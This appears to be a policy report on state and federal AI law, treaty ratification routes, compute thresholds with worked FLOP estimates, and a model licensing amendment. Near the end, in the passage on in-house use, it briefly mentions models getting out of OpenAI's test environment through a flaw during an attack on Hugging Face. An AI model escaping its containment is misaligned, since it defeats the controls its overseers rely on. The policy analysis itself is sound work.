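In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenging Colorado's AI law. It was the only state AI law that the December order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a different claim from saying that federal law overrides it.

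The court suspended enforcement until two weeks after its ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The state, xAI and the Justice Department had jointly asked for the pause. Colorado replaced the law before the court could rule.

Other lawsuits have also left the main question open. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes xAI's appeal over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A ruling that AB 2013 unlawfully compels speech could also threaten parts of SB 53. In September, a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not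 discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. As of late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the commission's theory as something to watch for.

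Congress could override conflicting state laws by passing a valid federal statute. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

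Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the bill. A treaty's implementing act could use the same method if it set one national minimum. Overriding state laws without replacing their duties with federal ones would leave the United States with even less to offer a treaty body than it has now.

### Three ways for the United States to join

International law uses the word "treaty" for almost any binding agreement between states. American law reserves it for one of three routes.

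| Route | Who approves it | Example | Could it support a license for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Only with an implementing act |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), 1993 | Yes, if the same act creates the license |
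| Executive agreement | The president alone | Agreement to free American hostages in Iran, 1981 | Only where an existing statute already allows one |

The first route is the hardest. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, and both houses must then pass the implementing act. Presidents use this route for only a small share of agreements. According to *Treaties Don't Exist*, an online essay, 94% of US international agreements from 1946 to 1999 took another form. The essay also cites a tax treaty with Chile that the United States signed in 2010 but did not ratify until 2023.

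A congressional-executive agreement would suit a licensing duty better than a Senate treaty, because a single act can approve the agreement, create the license and set the penalties. That would avoid a delay like the 18 months between ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention and passing the law to implement it. The agreement would also need fewer Senate votes. An AI bill would normally need 60 senators to end debate, while a treaty needs 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved NAFTA this way by 61 votes to 38, short of the two-thirds a treaty needs.

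Most specialists accept this route, though some scholars, notably Laurence Tribe of Harvard in the 1990s, have argued that it cannot replace the Senate's treaty power. Congress used it in 1972 to approve the interim arms control agreement with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of missile launchers. Senators might still insist on a treaty if the agreement restricted military AI.

An executive agreement is the fastest route but the weakest basis for a license. The Supreme Court has let presidents use such agreements to settle financial claims with other countries, including those arising from the Iran hostage crisis, but in *Medellín* it confined those rulings to narrow circumstances. A president would need a statute to order companies to seek permission for training. Federal law also bars the president from agreeing to significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an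 act of Congress, which could rule out this route for military AI.

The president could still carry out some duties under existing statutes, by requiring reports on training under the Defense Production Act, as in 2024, and licenses for transfers abroad under export law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the June 2026 executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The controls severely restricted an American company, but they rested on export law, which does not require a license for training in the United States.

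An executive agreement could even block a state disclosure law without replacing it. California once required insurers to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it conflicted with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era claims through a voluntary international commission, a policy set out in agreements with Germany and other countries. If a president agreed with other governments to handle AI incidents confidentially, a developer could cite that ruling against SB 53's publication duties. The courts might well confine the ruling to wartime claims, but until they decided, the United States could have a weakened state law and no federal duty in its place.

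## Which models each law catches: compute and revenue thresholds in 2026

However a country joined a treaty, its national law would have to cover every training run that the treaty covered. Existing laws fall well short of this. The draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, but the EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and those of the American states at 10^26.

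### The figures side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, puts safety duties on the developers of very large models. The act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds criteria on a model's technology and risk.

| Law or draft | Compute threshold | Other test | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
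| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission, through new guidelines |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | None | The Commission, through a delegated act |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None | The state legislature |
| The same states, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | The state legislature |
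| New York's June 2025 text, since repealed | Above 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | – |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Technology and risk criteria | The government, by decree |
| China | None | Public service that could influence opinion | – |
| Miotti's draft | Regulation above 10^21, ban above 10^24 | None | Member states, later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Approval from 10^22, ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | None | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
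| Scholefield and colleagues' draft | Not fixed | None | AI Safety Institutes |

The EU's lower figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if all it can do is play chess, transcribe speech or forecast the weather. The American state laws also cover only models designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA could therefore fall outside all of these laws, however much compute it took. Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold for such models, but no state has copied it. Both treaty drafts that give figures apply to AI training of any kind, although Scher and colleagues would let the technical body exempt specialised work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

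### Estimating compute from a model's size

An official who does not know how many chips a developer used can estimate the compute from the model's design instead, a method that the Commission's guidelines accept. The usual formula is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes about six operations per parameter per token.

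The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who used the total parameter count would get about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the EU's upper threshold.

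Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For a third case, suppose a young company with $20 million in revenue and heavy investor funding trains a model with a trillion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

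| | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, little revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the model is for its market | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data | The same, plus notification and the systemic-risk duties | The same as for 3.6 × 10^25 |
| California, New York and Illinois | None | None | Basic transparency report and incident reports, but no framework, registration or audit |
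| South Korea | None | None | Safety duties, if the model meets the other criteria |
| China, if the public can use the model | Filing | Filing | Filing |

The New York and Illinois duties start in 2027 or later. The two treaty drafts that give figures would both ban all three training runs if they were new, including the first, for which no American state requires anything.

The third company would train a model with twice the compute of the American threshold, but it would avoid the states' penalties because they apply only to large developers and its revenue is too low to qualify. New York's June 2025 text instead defined a large developer as someone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at half its peak 8-bit speed, the company's training run would cost about $140 million, so it would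 have counted as a large developer under that text. Legislators later replaced the spending test with one based on revenue.

The revenue test can also take effect late, because it uses the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028, perhaps long after training the model that earned the money.

### What counts toward the total

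The formula covers only the initial training. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. California's law has much the same rule.

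Neither law mentions synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act does, and counts the compute used to generate it toward a model's training compute. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude the compute used to generate the data. Under their proposal, inspectors would still have to check that the method was on the approved list.

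The difference matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Suppose a company has the 400-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes only the first two of the six operations, so it uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while training the small model uses 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The EU would count both, for a total of 9.8 × 10^23, less than a tenth of its upper threshold. The recital mentions generating the data but not training the model that generated it, so the 3.6 × 10^25 used to train the larger model would probably not count. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, the total would be 1.8 × 10^23, which is in the band that needs approval. New York's June 2025 text covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the final act has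 no such clause. The June text would not have covered this example, which would cost less than $1 million, but it would have covered larger ones.

Another problem is deciding who is responsible for a model that one company builds on another's. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

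Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, however large the original was. Under EU law, a company could use 120 times that much compute to modify the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model without becoming its provider. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, they would more than double the total without any of them crossing the one-third threshold.

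New York's act is unclear on whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. Compute from the original training run counts toward the model's total, so a lightly modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, which suggests that only compute the company itself uses counts. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute is probably not a frontier developer.

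The drafts measure compute in different units, which can change whether a training run is legal. Miotti's uses 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues' uses 16-bit equivalents. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits is legal under Miotti's ban but illegal under Scher and colleagues'. The state laws count every integer or floating-point operation the same, whatever its precision.

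### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's latest list, which ends with models from mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold. Another 22 were probably below it, but Epoch could not rule them out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, and Epoch gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been below the American threshold. In mid-2025, the EU's upper threshold caught at least 15 times as many known models as the American one.

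The number of models above the compute thresholds was rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

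These figures are a poor guide to how many license applications an authority would receive. Epoch does not count fine-tuned versions separately, and it can't count models that developers never reveal. It also leaves out many smaller models. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but classed only 156 as notable. A licensing authority would also have to deal with failed and abandoned runs.

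Outside estimates of training compute are also too rough to enforce a threshold, so an authority would need the developer's own records. Epoch AI considers its confident estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its likely ones to within a factor of 10 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. The EU and American thresholds differ by only a factor of 10. The largest training run Epoch lists is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but developers often don't publish their compute, and some may have passed that figure.

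### How well compute still tracks ability

Epoch's methods offer a test of how closely training compute follows ability. When a developer does not disclose a model's compute, Epoch sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest of those models had used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, so the scores were a useful but imprecise guide. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but its developer had used only 1.0 × 10^24, less than a quarter as much.

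Epoch did not apply the method to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because these models may not follow the same pattern. In 2025 such models further weakened the link between training compute and capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

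Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it. The same threshold might also have missed GPT-5, its stronger successor, but the state laws also count compute used for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI may have used a lot of that for GPT-5.

Transformer attributes the pause in larger training runs mainly to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving a model after its initial training, and expects both to be temporary. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told the newsletter that he did not expect a new initial training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If developers return to larger runs, compute may again be a better guide to which models are the most capable. Even then, an old threshold would not be safe to rely on, because smaller models would keep improving too.

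None of these laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. Customers can often get better results by letting a model work longer or running many copies at once, and this is becoming easier. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In a November 2026 item, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A model that was below every threshold when its training ended can therefore do more a year later without further training.

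Compute is still a reasonable first filter because it separates a university's experiment from a frontier model before training starts. It is much less reliable for ranking two models whose training compute differs by less than a factor of ten. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and says it may later consider benchmarks. A treaty could keep the compute threshold for licenses and also let an authority designate smaller models based on capability tests, as the EU already allows. Designation would come too late to stop the training run that produced the model, but the authority could still control further training.

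### A limit that national law may lower but not raise

The treaty could accommodate the different figures by setting the highest threshold a state may use and letting each state choose a lower one. Miotti's Article XI already lets states regulate below the treaty's thresholds or add other criteria, such as benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities. The EU could then keep its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models even if the treaty's were higher.

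The arrangement leaves open where the limit should be. At 10^26 operations, the American figure would comply, but the treaty would miss the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25. At 10^25, the EU's figure would still comply, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 would not need a license. At 10^24, the treaty would cover all three cases above, but every existing law would have to change. The treaty would also have to specify how to count compute. Otherwise, a state could adopt the right number but exclude the compute used for synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

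### Dropping the revenue test

A licensing treaty has little need for a revenue test, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has few customers. Removing the test would burden few small companies at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $70 million at the rental price assumed above, and a developer that can afford the run can also afford the paperwork.

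The case is harder at the low end. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues' approval duty begins, costs about $7,000 on the same assumptions. Universities and very small companies train models of that size. A revenue test would be the wrong way to spare them, because it would also exempt the well-funded laboratory in the third case. It would be better to let the technical body presume approval for kinds of work it considers safe, as Scher and colleagues propose. A national law could pair this with a short form for small runs. A test based on compute cost would also be better than a revenue test, but it would weaken as chips became cheaper, because the same run could fall below $100 million within a year or two.

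### Keeping the figures current

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training compute grows and as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a threshold set at today's frontier would be 1/25 of the frontier level in two years and would catch many ordinary models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train now would take about 10^23 in two years.

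The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. A developer that expected either country to object could wait out the 30 days. National law would also have to say what happens to a run already under way, such as whether a company must stop if it has used 6 × 10^23 FLOP of a planned 9 × 10^23 when the ban threshold drops to 5 × 10^23.

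Few existing laws would allow thresholds to be updated quickly enough to keep up. South Korea's government could change its threshold by decree, without a vote in the legislature. The European Commission can change its 10^23 criterion by revising its own guidelines. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission has already raised the figure once, after deciding that the smaller models in its examples were non-commercial research projects and unrepresentative of what the act should cover.

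The EU's 10^25 threshold takes longer to change. Under Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend it by delegated act when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Those reasons could support a lower figure as well as a higher one. But the European Parliament and the member governments have at least three months to object, so the Commission could not normally match an emergency change that lasts 30 days.

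Political pressure in Europe has also gone in the opposite direction from the draft treaties. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated act of July 2026.

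California and New York would need new statutes to change their thresholds, and Illinois, which wrote the same figures into its act, appears to need one too. China has no compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the American threshold but not lower it.

An American law that automatically adopted whatever threshold the treaty body chose would be legally risky. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States joined, treating them as international commitments rather than federal law. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a federal agency to adopt each new threshold by regulation, with a deadline short enough to meet the treaty's own.

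## What it would take to turn a disclosure law into a licensing law

A lower threshold brings more training runs under a law, but a developer that only has to report a run can start it even if officials object. A licensing law adds points at which the developer must stop and wait for officials to decide. The laws now in force have almost no such points.

### One model, from January to October

Suppose that a Californian company with several billion dollars in revenue decides on 15 January 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It trains the model from 1 March to 30 June, uses it in-house from July and releases it in October in the United States, the EU and China. (American developers rarely offer chatbots to the Chinese public, but a Chinese company would meet the same filing rules.)

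| | European Commission, Brussels | Office of Emergency Services, Sacramento | Department of Financial Services, Albany | Cyberspace Administration, Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, planning | Notice by 29 January, if the company already "knows" | Nothing | The company's name, owners and contacts, but not its plan | Nothing |
| March to June, training | Otherwise, notice by about 19 March | Nothing | Nothing new | Nothing |
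| July to September, in-house use | Documents and access, on request | First risk summary, around the end of September | A similar summary | Application for a public service, around August |
| October, release | Model report, if the company signed the Code of Practice | Published transparency report | Published transparency report | Listing of the service |
| Could it say no? | Only through an urgent order after a suspected breach | No | Not on safety grounds | Only to the public launch |

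The March date assumes that the training run proceeds at a steady pace and passes 10^25 operations around 5 March. It also assumes that the AI Act applies from the start of training, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the act's research exemption as covering training. If a court agreed, the company could argue that it owed no notice until shortly before October.

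On the Commission's reading, officials in Brussels would know about the model eight months before its release, but the company would never have to wait for their answer. The authority in Beijing would be the first that could delay anything, and it could delay only the Chinese launch. That would happen in the autumn, when the company would already have been using the model for weeks. The US government might ask for a voluntary review before October under an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats as licensing in practice.

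### The parts of a licensing law

To become a licensing law, a disclosure law would mainly need a ban on proceeding without permission. New York's act already forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and legislators could replace the statement with a license for the particular model. The ban should apply separately to training, in-house use and release, because a model may turn out more capable than its developer predicted. It matters most before an open release, because compliance measures may be harder to apply once a model is open source, according to recital 112 of the AI Act (in Mishcon de Reya's copy).

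Officials also need criteria for refusal, which are difficult to write for AI. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti expects that governments will have to prove danger, and recommends tests strong enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to produce evidence of safety.

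To grant a training license, the authority would have to judge the developer's plan, because there would be no finished model to test. Belfield suggests asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. It would cover the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the developer's security and its plans for testing. An official could refuse a plan with weak security without predicting exactly what the model could do.

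The law must also set a deadline for the authority's decision and specify what happens if the authority misses it. In one version of the MIRI treaty, silence counts as approval after 30 days. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for a compulsory federal evaluation before release, letting the developer go ahead without penalty if the evaluators run out of time, staff or hardware. Approval by default protects companies from delays, but it would also let a government disable the system by cutting the authority's budget. If silence counted as refusal, the same cut would halt frontier training, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

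Conditions let an authority approve a training run that it would otherwise refuse. The authority might require an isolated test environment or a pause for evaluation halfway through. EU law has a rough substitute in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets a provider offer to reduce a systemic risk and lets the European Commission make the offer binding. Under a licensing law, the authority would set the conditions before the run began.

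The authority needs to be able to suspend a license immediately if the developer breaks its conditions or new evidence emerges. If a four-month training run could continue during a three-month hearing, the developer might finish it before the ruling. The developer needs written reasons and a right to appeal to a court.

Licensing would also require staff who can judge the applications. Belfield expects five to ten companies to make one or two frontier runs each a year, which would give the authority 5 to 20 training applications a year. The 40 people who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office might manage that many, but probably not the number that would arrive if licensing started at 10^22 operations.

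### The shortest amendment

A legislature could turn a notification duty, like the one that developers owe the European Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act, into a license with seven clauses, in outline:

1. A developer must notify the authority at least 45 days before starting a training run above the threshold, and must submit a safety case.
2. Nobody may start the run, use the trained model or release it without the authority's written permission for that step.
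3. The authority shall refuse permission if it finds that the risk is unacceptable or that the developer has not supplied enough information to assess it.
4. The authority shall decide within 45 days and give written reasons. Silence is not permission, but after the deadline the developer may ask a court to order a decision within 14 days.
5. The authority may attach conditions, and may suspend or withdraw permission with immediate effect if the developer breaks them or new evidence shows a greater risk.
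6. The developer may appeal to a court, which shall hear the case urgently. The ban continues in the meantime.
7. Application fees shall pay for expert staff, and the act's highest penalties apply to anyone who proceeds without permission.

Clause 2 alone would create the license, and the other clauses would make it workable. The Californian company would apply on 15 January and receive a decision by 1 March, the day it planned to start training. It would have to apply again by mid-May to use the model in July. Training would not have finished by then, so the company would have to send the final test results later or accept a delay.

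An EU version would also have to cover training on EU territory for customers elsewhere.

### How regulators license reactors and medicines

Other industries have operated under these rules for decades. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of American AI regulation, include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among their regulatory models. Aaron Scher is also the lead author of the MIRI treaty draft.

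| Part | Reactors, NRC | New medicines, FDA |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Construction and operation | Human trials, then sale |
| Main criterion | Adequate protection of public health and safety | Safety, and substantial evidence that the medicine works |
| Review time | Nearly four years for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia (2008 to 2012) | 30 days for a trial plan; a target of about a year for a standard application to sell |
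| Effect of silence | No permission | The trial may begin, but the company may not sell the medicine |
| Conditions | Technical limits on operation | Warnings, further studies, restricted distribution |
| Suspension | Orders that take effect immediately | A hold on the trial, or withdrawal of approval |
| Appeal | Agency hearing, then federal court | Agency hearing, then federal court |
| Cost | More than $500 million for NuScale to prepare one design application | An application fee of $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, on top of the trials |

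The reactor timetable would be too slow for AI. A four-year review would outlast several generations of models, and even the 18-month limit that President Trump ordered for new reactors in May 2025 is more than four times as long as the example's training run. The cost would also be out of proportion, since NuScale spent more than twice as much on its application as the run would cost, which is about $210 million at the rental price used earlier for H100 chips. A fee like the FDA's would add about 2% to the cost of the run.

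Reactor licensing is still a useful model for the order of decisions. Mark and Scher note that a builder needs one permission to construct a reactor and another to operate it, and must include features that prevent accidents. They suggest that the AI equivalents of these features are isolating models from outside networks and preventing the theft of weights.

The FDA's 30-day rule for clinical trials is a better guide to timing. The agency reviews a trial plan quickly and can place a hold on it, then examines the results much more closely before the company may sell the drug. An AI authority could likewise review a training plan in a few weeks and do most of its work on the finished model. The comparison is weakest on evidence, because drug reviewers have results from controlled trials in patients, and AI evaluators have no test as authoritative.

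### The argument over licensing

Supporters of disclosure, such as the American Enterprise Institute, emphasize that it can adapt quickly. A company can rewrite its testing methods in a week, whereas an agency may need a year to amend a regulation. Mark and Scher favor approval regulation in principle, but they largely concede this point and consider agency rulemaking procedures the largest obstacle to such regulation. The best answer is to put technical detail in each license rather than in the regulation, so that an authority can set new requirements at the next application.

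Another objection is that licensing favors large firms. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* describes how this happens with medicines and pesticides. When approval rules become stricter, existing products often keep their old approval, so their makers gain an advantage over newcomers and then lobby to preserve it. An AI law that exempted every model already in use would give today's leading developers the same advantage.

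Belfield replies that only very large companies and their partners can afford frontier runs, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. This is convincing at 10^26 operations but not at 10^22, where a run costs a few thousand dollars. Legislators could reduce the advantage of companies that already have models by requiring them to apply for licenses for those models too, for instance within a year.

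Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression. Licensing would increase that power, since an administration could delay the license of a company it disliked. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals reduce the danger, though a company with an urgent release might still give in to the administration's demands rather than sue.

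OpenAI also opposes giving one office a veto, though it has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision. Its plan would require developers to have the most capable models evaluated by the Commerce Department's CAISI, which could only recommend changes. Developers would decide whether to release the models and would publish the findings with their response. OpenAI wants CAISI to build its expertise before taking on these duties, which is sensible advice for a licensing authority too.

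The case for licensing is that disclosure leaves every such decision to the developer. The company in the example could report a serious danger in September and release the model in October if its own framework allowed it. Mark and Scher add that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation agency in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They fear there may be no recovery from a comparable failure with very advanced AI.

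A license can also cover in-house use, when a model may already be dangerous. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a licensing authority could have set conditions for OpenAI's test environment, but its inspectors might well have missed the flaw that let the models out. Transparency rules can cover in-house use too, and OpenAI wants independent assessors to examine it periodically. The company would keep using its models while the assessors reported what they found.

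The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of uncertainty while tests remain immature. Disclosure leaves the public exposed to a model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous, while licensing makes the developer wait. A state that has joined a treaty requiring prior authorization has already chosen licensing, and has to concentrate on making its decisions fast and fair.

### Free speech objections in the United States

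American developers could challenge both the reports and the license under the First Amendment. The reporting duty is easier to defend than the license if the reports contain plain facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation, because that compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A figure for planned compute is a fact, but a company could more plausibly describe a compulsory assessment of catastrophic risk as an opinion.

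Prior approval raises the problem of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone hears it. The closest case is that of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who in the 1990s needed a license under arms export rules to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The panel's reasoning applied to source code, which programmers read, but not to object code, which instructs machines.

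Many lawyers put model weights in the second category. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they function mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written while SB 1047 was pending, adds that no human writes or can read them. It compares a safety rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy. But it accepts that a court should strike down standards that officials deliberately made impossible to meet.

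Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are close to pure speech. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a license could survive even that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful methods and did not require proof of an imminent attack. Courts have been even more lenient when a rule targets what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocks DVDs.

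The Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025. They advise legislators to assume strong First Amendment protection and include four safeguards that courts have required of licensing schemes for speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also recommends including First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

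Putting the burden of proof on the authority is the hardest safeguard to combine with safety licensing, because reactor builders and drug companies have to prove their own case. As a compromise, clause 3 of the outline above requires the authority to make a finding before it refuses a license, but lets it base that finding on a lack of information. A court that regarded training as speech might still reject a lack of information as a ground for refusal.

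Requiring a license to train a model should be easier to defend than requiring one to publish, since a training run is a computation that communicates nothing to the public. Bans on research are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The MIRI treaty's ban on some algorithm research could face the same test.

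### Steps short of a full license

A government that cannot pass all seven clauses might start with registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) gives registration of frontier models as an example of the legal infrastructure states need to make and apply rules. A government could also impose a waiting period after notification, or license only the largest training runs.

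| Arrangement | Can the authority prevent a run? | Would it satisfy a treaty requiring prior authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration or notification | No | No |
| Compulsory evaluation before release, without a veto | No | No |
| License for release only | No | No, if the treaty covers training |
| Waiting period without a power to object | No, it can only prepare | No |
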